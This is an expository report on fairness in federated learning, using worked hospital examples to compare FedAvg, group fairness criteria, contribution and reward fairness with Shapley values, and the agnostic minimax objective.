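# Contribution fairness and group fairness in federated learning: agnostic and minimax objectives

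## Federated learning, clients and sensitive groups

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold and do not pool. A hospital keeps its patient records, or a phone its typed messages, and shares only the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method and developed it for phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Google, Apple and Meta have since built production systems for it (*Federated Learning in Practice*, 2024). Hospitals and banks have a further reason to use it, because confidentiality rules or the law often keep them from sharing records.

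A shared model can be unfair to some parties by serving them worse than others or by hardly reflecting their data, and fairness between parties has several competing meanings. The model may also treat people of one sex, race or age worse than everyone else, regardless of which party holds their records. To relate these kinds of unfairness, we need to describe the training and introduce a few definitions and some notation.

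### One round of training

Researchers call the parties clients and the computer that coordinates them the server. A model is in practice a long list of numbers called parameters, written w. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the true answers.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical training round. The server picks some of the available clients and sends them the current parameters and a training program. Each chosen client runs the program on its own data, adjusting the parameters to reduce the loss on those data. The clients send back their results, and the server combines them into a new model, which is the starting point for the next round. Training a model for phones usually takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

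The standard way of combining the results is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced. The server takes a weighted mean of the returned parameters, and each client's weight is its share of the data:

w_new = Σ_k (n_k / n) · w_k

Here w_k is what client k returns, n_k is the number of records it holds and n is the total. Suppose three clients hold 600, 300 and 100 records and return the values 1, 2 and 4 for some parameter. The new value is 0.6 · 1 + 0.3 · 2 + 0.1 · 4 = 1.6, whereas a plain mean would give 2.33. If only some clients take part in a round, n includes only their records. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, write the algorithm in this form for 21 Brazilian hospitals.

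The weights come from the objective. Let the client loss L_k(w) be the model's mean loss over the records of client k. FedAvg then aims to minimise

F(w) = Σ_k (n_k / n) · L_k(w)

L_k is a sum over n_k records divided by n_k, so the n_k cancels and F(w) is the mean loss over all n records. Each record has equal weight, so a client's weight is proportional to its number of records.

A gradient step moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If each client takes one such step on all its data, the weighted mean is the same step that a central computer would have taken on the pooled data. FedAvg lets clients take many steps before each averaging, which reduces communication but makes the match approximate. McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that averaging separately trained neural networks can produce an arbitrarily bad model. In their experiments, it worked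 well when the networks had started from the same parameters, as clients do in every round. Their largest test was to predict the next word in social media posts by more than 500,000 authors, with each author as a client. FedAvg needed 35 rounds to reach an accuracy that took 820 rounds with one step per round.

### A few hospitals or millions of phones

Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-silo federations, whose clients are organisations such as hospitals, from cross-device federations, whose clients are phones and other devices. A cross-silo federation typically has between 2 and 100 clients. The server can identify each one, almost all are always available, and each can take part in every round. A cross-device federation can have up to ten billion clients, of which the server selects 50 to 5,000 for a round. A given phone will probably take part only once, the server cannot address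 it individually, and 5 per cent or more of the participants drop out before the round ends. A method that must store information about each client between rounds is therefore much easier to run with hospitals than with phones.

The settings also differ in whether the clients are the people the model affects. Phone owners both supply the data and use the model (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025, *Fairness in Federated Learning*), whereas a hospital or bank acts as the client and applies the model to its patients or customers.

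Vaid, Jaladanki and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning of Electronic Health Records to Improve Mortality Prediction*, give a real cross-silo case. They used FedAvg on the records of 4,029 COVID-19 patients at five Mount Sinai hospitals in New York to predict death within seven days of admission. At all five, the federated neural network ranked patients by risk better than a network trained on that hospital's records alone. The hospitals differed in size and racial makeup. The largest, with 1,644 patients, had 41 per cent of the weight in the average, and the smallest, with 485, had 12 per cent. Black patients made up 53 per cent of the sample in Brooklyn and 12 per cent in Queens.

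Federated learning does not always benefit every client. In the Brazilian federation, Wichmann and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Their federated neural network scored 0.06 higher than the local ones on average, but 0.09 lower at one hospital.

### One data set, divided two ways

In an invented example, three hospitals train a model to predict which patients will need specialist care after discharge. Patients with a positive prediction get a place in a care programme. Age is the sensitive attribute, meaning a characteristic such as sex, race or age that divides people into groups and may affect how they are treated. *Mitigating Bias in Federated Learning* (Abay, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses the term in this sense. The sensitive groups are patients under 65 ("younger") and patients aged 65 and over ("older").

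| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 480 | 180 | 40 | 700 |
| Older patients | 120 | 120 | 60 | 300 |
| All patients | 600 | 300 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share younger | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Share older | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The columns divide the thousand records by client, and the rows divide them by sensitive group. The client loss L_k is the model's average loss over the records in client k's column. The group loss r_a is its average loss over the records in group a's row, regardless of which client holds them.

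No single hospital can compute the group loss of the older patients, but the three can assemble it. Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *Federating for Learning Group Fair Models*, write it as

r_a = Σ_k (n_{a,k} / n_a) · r_{a,k}

where n_{a,k} is the number of people of group a at client k, n_a is their number everywhere, and r_{a,k} is the mean loss that client k finds on its own members of the group. For the older patients the hospitals' weights are 120/300, 120/300 and 60/300, or 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the hospitals find losses of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the group loss is 0.16 + 0.20 + 0.14 = 0.50.

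The shares in the table, leaving out the last column, form the composition matrix P. Its entry P_{a,k} = n_{a,k} / n_k is the share of group a in the data of client k. Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, use this matrix to connect the two divisions, on the assumption that people of the same group follow the same statistical pattern at every client. The model's loss on a group is then the same everywhere, and

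L_k = Σ_a P_{a,k} · r_a

The loss is 0.2 for younger patients and 0.5 for older patients at every hospital, so Hospital 1 has a loss of 0.8 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.26. Hospitals 2 and 3 have losses of 0.32 and 0.38. The overall loss is 0.29, whether computed as a weighted average over the hospitals (0.6 · 0.26 + 0.3 · 0.32 + 0.1 · 0.38) or over the groups (0.7 · 0.2 + 0.3 · 0.5).

The assumption can fail badly in real hospitals. In the data of Vaid and colleagues, women made up 44.7 per cent of patients at Mount Sinai's Brooklyn site and 45.1 per cent at Morningside, yet 24.2 per cent of the Brooklyn patients died within a week, compared with 12.4 per cent at Morningside. This gap could not arise if women had the same death rate at both sites and men did too. In such cases, the formula for L_k must use each hospital's own group losses r_{a,k} in place of r_a.

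The mixture weights λ = (λ_1, …, λ_K) determine how much each of the K clients' distributions counts in the mixture. They are non-negative and sum to one. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, write D_k for the distribution from which client k draws its data and D_λ = Σ_k λ_k · D_k for the mixture. The model's expected loss on the mixture is the λ-weighted sum of its expected losses on the clients' distributions.

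FedAvg sets λ_k = n_k / n, which here gives λ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The people on whom the model will be used may not come in those proportions, so *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) treats the true weights as unknown. Multiplying the composition matrix by λ gives the weight of each sensitive group in the mixture. Older patients have a weight of 0.3 under FedAvg and would have 0.4 if the three hospitals were weighted equally.

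### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Group loss measures how wrong a model is about a group. Other criteria compare the decisions that follow. Let Ŷ = 1 stand for the favourable prediction (a place in the programme), Y = 1 for the true outcome (the patient does need the care) and A for the patient's group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, state both of the criteria that federated learning research has since borrowed most often. Demographic parity holds when every group receives the favourable prediction at the same rate:

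Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = younger) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = older)

Equalized odds holds when the rates are equal among people with the same true outcome:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = younger, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = older, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0

With y = 1, this compares true positive rates, the share of patients in need who get a place. With y = 0, it compares false positive rates, the share of patients not in need who get one. Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that compares only the true positive rates.

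Suppose that 200 of the 700 younger patients and 100 of the 300 older ones need the care. Two models make the same predictions for the younger patients but different predictions for the older ones.

| | Places for those in need | Places for those not in need | Places overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patients, either model | 160 of 200 (80%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 210 of 700 (30%) |
| Older patients, Model 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 90 of 300 (30%) |
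| Older patients, Model 2 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 100 of 300 (33%) |

Model 1 satisfies demographic parity, since 30 per cent of each group get a place, but it misses half of the older patients who need one. Model 2 satisfies equalized odds and gives older patients slightly more places, because need is slightly more common among them. A model that made no mistakes would always satisfy equalized odds, as Hardt and colleagues note, but it would satisfy demographic parity only if need were equally common in both groups.

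Deleting age from the records would not guarantee either criterion, because other features can reveal a patient's age. According to *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (Salazar, Araújo and colleagues, 2024), researchers report how far a model falls short as either the difference between the groups' rates (ideally 0) or their ratio (ideally 1). For Model 1, the groups' true positive rates differ by 30 percentage points. The gap at a single hospital can also differ from the gap across all patients.

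### How federation can add bias

Any model can pick up bias from its data. Federated training can also introduce bias through how it selects and weights clients.

A phone usually joins training only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, so day-shift and night-shift workers can end up taking part at different times. McMahan and colleagues expected speakers of American and British English to plug in their phones at different hours, which would link availability to the text the model learns from. FedAvg relies on all clients taking part or on the server sampling them uniformly. According to *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2025), real availability depends on battery level, usage and network conditions, and the server often lacks information about how.

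A selected phone also has to finish in time to contribute. A server that needs M results and expects a fraction d of the phones to fail starts the round with M / (1 − d) of them. To get 950 results at a 5 per cent failure rate, it starts with 1,000. If it closes the round at the 950th result, the slowest 50 phones have no influence on that update. Slow phones tend to be older, and their owners poorer. A phone can also be slow because it has a lot of data to process, so the cut-off works against heavy users, while the n_k / n weights of FedAvg favour them. Which effect is larger depends on the system. In a later revision of their survey, Avent and colleagues suggest measuring how often each device can expect to contribute and treating any unevenness as a sign of bias, but leave a systematic study to future research. This measure leaves out people who own no suitable device.

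Hospitals and banks are nearly always online, so the remaining sources of bias to consider are the make-up of their data and the weight each client receives. Abay and colleagues give the example of a bank whose branches train a loan model together, where a branch near a women's college will hold mostly women's records. That branch's influence on the model then depends on whether branches are weighted equally or by the amount of data they hold. Bias can persist even when the branches' data are similar, as it did in Abay and colleagues' experiments.

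Any of this is hard to detect at the server, which typically has no access to sensitive attributes. In the three-hospital case, the server has the patient counts of 600, 300 and 100 because it needs them to compute the average, but it does not have the number of older patients unless the hospitals disclose it.

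## What fairness between the participating parties can mean

In 2020 Abay and colleagues wrote that the few earlier papers on fairness in federated learning dealt only with "contribution fairness", meaning that the global model learns from all parties equally. They contrasted this with fairness related to sensitive attributes. None of the three papers they cited quite fits the description.

Mohri and colleagues' agnostic method trains a model for the least favourable mixture of the clients' distributions, which rarely gives clients equal weights. Their paper also has a short section on sensitive attributes, in which classes of people such as women and men take the place of clients.

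*Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2020) trains image classifiers for species and landmarks and makes no claim about fairness. However, its FedVC method does even out how much the selected clients train in each round. Each trains on 256 images, so a client with 3,000 images takes 4 training steps instead of 46. But the server selects clients in proportion to their data, so a client with ten times the images takes part ten times as often. The method was meant to improve training, and on one split of the species photos it raised accuracy after 5,000 rounds from 48.7 to 52.8 per cent.

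The last is *Think Locally, Act Globally*, by Liang, Liu and colleagues (2020), who average client updates weighted by data size, as FedAvg does. The July 2020 version also deals with sensitive attributes. Each device converts its raw data into a compact representation, and a shared model makes predictions from the representations. In a test on income prediction, they trained the representations so that a second network could not recover race or gender from them. Where devices held similar data, that network's score fell from 65.5 under FedAvg to 50.1, where 50 is equivalent to guessing. The accuracy of the income predictions fell from 83.7 to 82.1 per cent.

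Abay and colleagues also made the narrower claim that none of these papers had checked its models against well-known fairness metrics. That seems right. Liang and colleagues tested whether a network could recover race and gender, which is not a test of demographic parity or equalized odds.

"Learning from parties equally" could mean giving each client equal weight, giving each client an equally good model, or protecting whichever client does worst. Other researchers use "contribution fairness" differently, to mean rewarding clients in line with their contributions.

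### Equal influence

Read literally, the phrase means that every client has the same mixture weight:

λ_k = 1/K for every client k

The server then minimises (1/K) · Σ_k L_k(w), the plain average of the client losses. Each of the three hospitals gets a weight of one third instead of FedAvg's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

If only some clients take part in each round, the server's rule for selecting them matters as much as the weights it gives their updates. A client's average influence is roughly proportional to q_k · a_k, where q_k is its chance of selection and a_k is the weight of its update. FedAvg, as Hsu and colleagues implement it, selects clients uniformly and weights their updates by data size, while FedVC selects clients by data size and weights their updates uniformly, so influence is proportional to data size in both. Taik and colleagues describe two standards for participation alone: an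 equal chance of selection for every client, or a guaranteed minimum number of rounds. Large clients can still dominate the average when a server meets either standard.

Hospital 3 could complain that its patients barely affect the model under FedAvg. Equal weights give them more influence, but Hospital 1's patients could then complain that each record from Hospital 3 counts six times as much as each of theirs. Equal weights also make the average loss noisier. If individual losses vary equally at all three hospitals, weighting the hospitals equally makes the average over all 1,000 records as noisy as an ordinary average over 600.

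Equal weights also do not ensure that the model learns equally from every party, as an experiment by Abay and colleagues suggests. They gave two parties 3,735 census records each and trained a joint model to predict income. One party had mostly members of the privileged group (men, or white people) and the other mostly members of the unprivileged group. Because the parties had the same number of records, weighting them by data size was the same as weighting them equally. Yet in most of the splits, the model's predictions were closer to the pattern in the second party's data. In the most extreme split, where each party held only one of the two groups, the joint model was about as biased as the second party's own model.

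### Equal results and the worst result

Client parity concerns how well the model serves each client, whatever weights produced it:

L_1(w) = L_2(w) = … = L_K(w)

Fairness can also be measured by accuracy instead of loss. Exact equality across clients is rare, so researchers usually report how much accuracy varies. *ATR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for federated learning, uses the standard deviation of accuracy across the clients' domains. Among the papers that Taik and colleagues reviewed, the dominant definition of performance fairness treats a model as fairer when its performance has a smaller variance across clients. Under this definition, a hospital could complain if the model makes more mistakes there than elsewhere.

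Minimax client fairness looks only at the largest loss:

minimise over w: max_k L_k(w)

The agnostic objective of Mohri and colleagues reduces to minimizing the largest client loss when it allows every mixture of the clients' data distributions. By this standard, the worst-served client can complain if another model would have made the largest loss smaller, but not merely because other clients do better.

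Suppose the three hospitals can choose among three models. Model A has the losses from the earlier example, and the losses for the other two are invented for comparison.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Average by data size | Plain average | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Model B | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
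| Model C | 0.30 | 0.325 | 0.35 | 0.313 | 0.325 | 0.35 |

FedAvg's objective and the equally weighted objective both favour Model A. Client parity favours Model B, although that model is worse than Model A for two hospitals and no better for the third. A low spread across clients therefore means little unless the losses are also known. Minimax client fairness favours Model C, which helps Hospital 3 but somewhat worsens results for the other two. Other objectives, such as q-FFL, compromise between the average client and the worst one.

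### Reward in line with contribution

In the other use of "contribution fairness", the clients' rewards are at issue. Taik and colleagues trace it to a 2020 paper by Yu and colleagues, for whom a data owner's payoff should be positively related to its contribution. If c_k is the contribution of client k and u_k its reward, the basic requirement is that

u_i > u_j whenever c_i > c_j

A stricter version requires the ratio of reward to contribution, u_k / c_k, to be the same for every client. The reward may be money or a better model. *Federated Fairness Analytics* (2024) scores incentive schemes by how uniform this ratio is. A hospital that paid specialists to label thousands of scans could complain if it received no more than a hospital that contributed almost nothing.

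Yu and colleagues added two criteria about the timing of payments. A client's regret is the difference between what it should have received and what it has received so far. Regret distribution fairness keeps differences in regret between clients small, and expectation fairness limits how much regret varies. According to *Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning* (2021), these criteria suit federations that pay clients gradually out of the model's future earnings.

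The reward sense is now the usual one. *Fairness and Privacy in Federated Learning and Their Implications in Healthcare* (2023) and *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) both use it. In the second paper, the term closest to what Abay and colleagues meant is "client-level fairness", the equitable participation of all clients.

"Collaborative fairness" is a common name for the reward sense, but its use varies too. *FedFair* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applies it both to payment schemes and to agnostic federated learning, which involves no payments and does not measure contributions. Grouping the two suits that paper's purpose, which is to separate fairness between parties from the model's fairness towards groups of people. This report names them separately because they can conflict. From here on, contribution fairness means that every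 client counts equally, and collaborative fairness means that reward follows contribution.

### Measuring a contribution with Shapley values

A federation has to measure its clients' contributions to reward them. The most common measure is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which is the amount a client adds, averaged over all the orders in which the clients could have joined.

Suppose the three hospitals test their models on the same 100 patients. Guessing gets 50 of them right. The invented results for each possible coalition are:

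| Hospitals that train the model | Correct predictions | Gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 24 |
| 2 | 68 | 18 |
| 3 | 56 | 6 |
| 1 and 2 | 80 | 30 |
| 1 and 3 | 77 | 27 |
| 2 and 3 | 71 | 21 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 83 | 33 |

If Hospital 1 joins first, it adds 24 correct predictions. Hospital 2 then adds 6, and Hospital 3 adds 3. There are six possible orders:

| Order of joining | Hospital 1 adds | Hospital 2 adds | Hospital 3 adds |
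|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 24 | 6 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 24 | 6 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 12 | 18 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 12 | 18 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 21 | 6 | 6 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 12 | 15 | 6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 17.5 | 11.5 | 4 |

The Shapley values sum to 33, the gain of the full federation. Dividing the reward in proportion to them gives the parties 53, 35 and 12 per cent.

*ATR-Bench* gives the general formula, here without its scaling factor:

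φ_k = (1/K) · Σ_S [A(S ∪ {k}) − A(S)] / C(K−1, |S|)

The sum runs over every coalition S that excludes client k, including the empty one. A(S) is the accuracy of the model that S trains, and C(K−1, |S|) is the number of such coalitions with the same size as S. Hospital 3 adds 6 to the accuracy of the empty coalition, 3 to that of either other hospital alone and 3 to that of both together. Its value is (6 + (3 + 3)/2 + 3) / 3 = 4, as in the table.

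*Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* (2020) describes several simpler ways of dividing a payoff. An equal split would give each hospital 11 of the 33 points and ignore contributions. Individual profit-sharing is based on what each client achieves alone, here 24, 18 and 6 points, so it ignores overlap between their data. The "labour union" scheme credits each client with what it adds to those who joined before it. Hospital 2 would receive 18 points if it joined first, but only 6 if it joined after Hospital 1. The Shapley value removes the advantage of joining early.

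The drawback of the Shapley value is that calculating it exactly requires a result for each of the 2^K coalitions of K participants, which is 8 for three hospitals but more than two million for a federation of 21. Practical schemes therefore use estimates. *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* (2022) describes a federated version that requires no extra communication. It also notes that most reward schemes apply fixed rules without explicitly defining proportional fairness or offering a theoretical guarantee.

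### Effort or circumstance

What is fair to a hospital with less data may depend on why it has less. Donahue and Kleinberg (2021), in *Fairness in model-sharing games*, compare two pairs of hospitals. In the first pair, one hospital has little data because it is small and poorly resourced, and a reasonable aim is to bring its error close to the other's. In the second, the hospitals have similar resources but one has put less effort into collecting data, so it is reasonable to reward the hospital that put in more.

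They call the first aim egalitarian fairness. For some constant β ≥ 1, no client's error may exceed β times another's:

err_i / err_j ≤ β for all clients i and j

With β = 1, this is client parity. Their second aim, proportional fairness, is a form of collaborative fairness in which the contribution is the amount of data and the reward is low error. For any two clients with n_i ≤ n_j,

err_i ≤ α · (n_j / n_i) · err_j

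Under exact proportionality, a client with five times as much data as another has a fifth of the error. If α is below 1, the smaller client's error is less than five times the larger client's. Clients of different sizes cannot have errors that are both equal and exactly proportional.

Donahue and Kleinberg then ask what ordinary data-weighted averaging delivers in a simple task, where each client estimates the mean of its own population. Two quantities drive the error: μ, the average noise in the samples, and σ², which measures how much the true means differ between clients. Working alone, client j has an expected squared error of μ / n_j. In a federation with N samples in total, its error is

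err_j = μ / N + σ² · [Σ_{i≠j} n_i² + (Σ_{i≠j} n_i)²] / N²

The first term falls as the federation grows, because more data reduce the noise. The second rises with the share of data that comes from other clients, whose true means differ. In the worked example, where μ = 10 and σ² = 1, a small client with 6 samples has an error of 1.67 on its own.

| Large client's samples | Large client alone | Large client in federation | Small client in federation | Ratio of errors | Ratio of sizes |
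|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.491 | 1.57 | 3.19 | 3.33 |
| 30 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.67 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 40 | 0.250 | 0.251 | 1.73 | 6.89 | 6.67 |

With 20 samples at the large client, both clients gain from federating, and the small client's error is slightly lower than proportionality would imply. With 30, the errors are exactly proportional and neither client gains. With 40, the small client's error is higher than proportionality would imply, and both clients would be better off alone. This fits a general result in the paper that if a small client's error is higher than proportionality would imply, at least one member of the federation would do better to leave.

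The paper also proves a bound on how unequal the errors can become. If the largest client has at most c · μ/σ² samples, no client's error is more than 2c + 1 times another's. In the first row c is 2, so the bound is 5, and the actual ratio is 3.19. Within this bound, the smaller of two clients always has the higher error. Both results also cover linear regression when clients have many more samples than there are variables, but they do not automatically carry over to neural networks. Neither result accounts for whether a hospital contributes few samples because it lacks money or because it makes little effort, since n_k is the same in both cases.

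### A small clinic with rare patients

The amount of data also doesn't measure how unusual the data are. Suppose Hospital 3 is a small clinic whose 100 patients all have a rare disease that the other two hospitals never see.

Under FedAvg, those patients have a tenth of the weight, so the model can do badly on them with little effect on its average performance. Equal weights raise their share to a third, which should improve predictions for the clinic but will probably worsen them for the other two. Minimax client fairness would favour the clinic as long as it was the worst-served client and a better model for it existed. Client parity is riskier because, if the disease is hard to predict even with plenty of data, the only way to equalise the results may be to make the model worse for everyone else.

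What the clinic would receive under collaborative fairness depends on which patients are in the test set. In the Shapley example, suppose 90 of the 100 test patients have common diseases and 10 have the rare one. The model gets 5 of the 10 rare cases right without the clinic, which is no better than guessing, and 8 with it. On the common diseases, the clinic alone gets 48 right, compared with 45 by guessing, but it adds nothing once another hospital has joined. These figures match the totals given earlier, and the shares can be recalculated for other test sets.

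| Test patients | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common diseases only | 58% | 38% | 3% |
| 90 common, 10 rare | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| Common and rare count equally | 31% | 20% | 49% |

The clinic supplies the same records in every row, but its share of the reward ranges from almost nothing to almost half, depending on a choice by the server or the test's designer. A test set drawn from the usual patients would make the clinic look like a poor contributor, even though no other client could have supplied its data.

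### The dispute over reward schemes

This is the core of an objection by Taik and colleagues, who reviewed 121 papers on fairness and bias in federated learning published up to December 2024. They count 26 papers on collaborative fairness, or 21 per cent, but elsewhere in the article they put the share at "almost a third", which would be about 40.

Taik and colleagues argue that these reward schemes mainly protect the system from free-riders and attackers, and do less for the people it serves. A client with noisy or unusual data may lose out because its data differ from the majority's. Some schemes then give "low contributors" a degraded model. In healthcare and finance, which such papers often cite, patients or customers bear the consequences. They also warn of a feedback loop, in which clients with rare data receive smaller rewards and become more marginal. They regard free-riding as a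 security problem. They note that security researchers often acknowledge that a system may flag an honest client by mistake and provide a way to correct the error, whereas reward schemes often treat a penalty as fair in itself.

Supporters of rewards reply that federations need contributors. *ATR-Bench* notes that clients bear different labelling and computing costs. *Federated Fairness Analytics* warns that companies that get a poor deal may join a competitor's federation. Mukhtiar and colleagues add that treating all clients equally, whatever they contribute, makes it harder for the server to attract high-quality clients. If enough of them leave, the model gets worse for everyone who remains, including the clinic. Taik and colleagues accept that contribution-based rewards can be reasonable between parties of similar power, such as large companies.

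The reply is a good argument for compensating contributors but a weaker one for giving anyone a worse model. A federation could pay the hospitals that label the most data and still give every hospital the best model it has. Free-riders would still get a good model, so a federation of competing banks might reject this arrangement. Among hospitals, giving a low contributor a less accurate model harms patients who had no say in how much data their hospital supplied.

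There is little evidence on how often this would happen in practice. Taik and colleagues found that only one of the 26 papers on collaborative fairness included experiments on data relevant to its stated application.

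## Agnostic federated learning: training for the worst mixture of clients

FedAvg's weights reflect the training records, which may not represent the people who later use the model. Mohri and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model for phones. Most of the training data come from expensive phones, and 70 per cent of their owners are software engineers or other technical users. Cheaper phones supply little data but are the majority in use, and only 5 per cent of their owners are technical users. Suppose, using invented numbers, that expensive phones supply 90 per cent of the records but make up 10 per cent of the phones in use. If owners of the same kind of phone produce equally many records, technical users supply 63.5 per cent of the model's training data but make up 11.5 per cent of its users.

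Uneven participation can shift the training mixture further. *FedeRage* (2026), an agnostic method for clients with limited availability, therefore weights each client's distribution by how likely the client is to take part.

### The agnostic loss

Mohri and colleagues' answer is to avoid committing to one mixture. The server chooses a set Λ of mixture weights that it considers possible and judges each model by its loss on the least favourable of them. This is the agnostic loss:

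L_Λ(w) = max over λ in Λ of Σ_k λ_k · L_k(w)

Training minimizes L_Λ(w) over the parameters w. If Λ contains only FedAvg's weights, this is FedAvg's objective. If Λ contains every possible mixture, this is minimax client fairness, because a weighted average of the clients' losses is largest when all the weight is on the client with the highest loss.

Between these extremes, the choice of Λ can determine which model has the lowest agnostic loss. The table gives this loss for the three models compared earlier. The three hospitals have data shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Model A had the lowest average loss, Model B had equal losses across the hospitals, and Model C had the lowest maximum loss.

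| Mixtures allowed | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the data shares | 0.290 | 0.380 | 0.313 |
| Each weight within 0.1 of its data share | 0.302 | 0.380 | 0.318 |
| Each weight within 0.4 of its data share | 0.338 | 0.380 | 0.333 |
| Every mixture | 0.380 | 0.380 | 0.350 |

In the second row, Model A's worst mixture is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which gives 0.130 + 0.096 + 0.076 = 0.302. Model A is still the best choice there, and Model C becomes better only when Hospital 3's weight can rise much further. Whoever chooses Λ therefore decides how much protection the small hospital gets. If there is rough prior information about which mixtures are likely, the server can also add the logarithm of their prior probability to the loss, so that implausible mixtures count for less.

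The agnostic loss covers only populations that match some mixture of the clients. If the model is used at a fourth hospital whose patients don't resemble any mixture of the first three, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the distance between the new patients' distribution and the nearest allowed mixture.

### A game between learner and adversary

Minimising the agnostic loss is a two-player game over L(w, λ) = Σ_k λ_k · L_k(w). A learner chooses w to make L(w, λ) small, and an adversary, which Mohri and colleagues call "nature", chooses λ to make it large. The adversary is only a rule for updating the weights λ. At an equilibrium (w*, λ*), neither player can do better by changing only its own choice.

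The mathematics is simplest when the losses are convex in w, meaning that the line segment between any two points on the graph never passes below the graph. This holds for logistic regression but generally not for neural networks. With convex losses and suitably bounded choices, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the order in which the players move doesn't matter. The agnostic model w* then also minimises the ordinary weighted loss L(w, λ*), so a server that knew the hardest mixture λ* could look for w* by standard training with those fixed weights.

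When every mixture is allowed, λ* can give weight only to clients whose loss equals the largest loss, because moving weight from a client with a lower loss to one with a higher loss would raise the total. Any client with a smaller loss therefore has zero weight at the equilibrium, and w* would still be optimal if the server dropped that client's records.

### Stochastic-AFL

Standard stochastic training draws a random record and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on it. This works for an average, because a random record gives an unbiased estimate of the average gradient. It does not work directly for a maximum, since a random record does not indicate which client currently has the largest loss. Mohri and colleagues' algorithm, Stochastic-AFL, deals with this by training w and λ together. It repeats three steps:

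1. Estimate from sampled records how L(w, λ) changes with w and with λ.
2. Move w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Move λ a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then replace the result with the nearest point in Λ.

After T repetitions, the output is the average of all the w's along the way.

The third step is simple because the rate of change of L(w, λ) with respect to λ_k is the client loss L_k(w). Suppose the hospitals start with weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and Model A, whose losses are 0.26, 0.32 and 0.38. With a step size of 0.5, the server adds half of each loss to the matching weight and gets (0.73, 0.46, 0.29), which sum to 1.48. To find the nearest point that sums to 1, it subtracts 0.16 from each and gets (0.57, 0.30, 0.13). Hospital 3's weight rises by 0.03 because its loss is above the unweighted average of the three, and Hospital 1's weight falls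 by 0.03 because its loss is below that average. If the subtraction would make a weight negative, the server sets that weight to zero and adjusts the rest.

The server can estimate the gradient for w in two ways. It can take one random record from every client and weight the resulting gradients by λ, or it can pick a single client with probability λ_k and take one record from it. The second method takes about 1/K as much computation per step but is noisier when the clients differ, because each estimate reflects only one of them. To estimate the gradient for λ, the server can pick one client uniformly at random, multiply its sampled loss by K, and set the other clients' entries to zero.

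Unlike FedAvg, Stochastic-AFL needs new gradients from the clients after every step. This is manageable when the clients are a few hospitals. Later work, including *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging*, adapts the objective to large numbers of devices.

For convex losses, Mohri and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the output's agnostic loss and the smallest possible one is at most

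3 · R_w · √(σ_w² + G_w²) / √T + 3 · R_λ · √(σ_λ² + G_λ²) / √T

Here R_w and R_λ limit the size of w and λ, G_w and G_λ limit the gradients, and σ_w² and σ_λ² are the variances of the sampling noise. The bound shrinks as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many steps.

The worst-case number of training steps also grows with the number of clients, K. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the server samples one client at a time for λ, σ_λ² can be as large as K² and G_λ² as large as K. Keeping the second term of the bound at 0.1 then takes up to 10,800 steps for 3 clients and up to about 9 million for 100. Sampling a record from every client lowers these worst-case figures.

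The guarantee applies to the averaged w because the w from individual steps may circle around the equilibrium. Raising one client's weight improves the model for that client, the adversary then shifts weight to another, and the first client's loss rises again. The proof bounds how much each player could have gained, in hindsight, by making the best single choice at every step. Gradient steps keep that average gain on the order of 1/√T, and the gap is at most the sum of the two players' gains. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, Mohri and colleagues give another algorithm whose error shrinks faster, at a rate of log T / T, but neither result covers neural networks.

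### A constant label and a fair coin

Mohri and colleagues prove their first proposition with a two-client example that shows how far pooled training can be from the agnostic solution. Every record has the same features, so the model can only output a single number q, its probability that the label is 1. Client 1's label is always 1, while client 2's is 1 or 0 with equal probability. (The printed proof misdefines client 1, but its calculation uses this set-up.) Both clients hold the same number of records.

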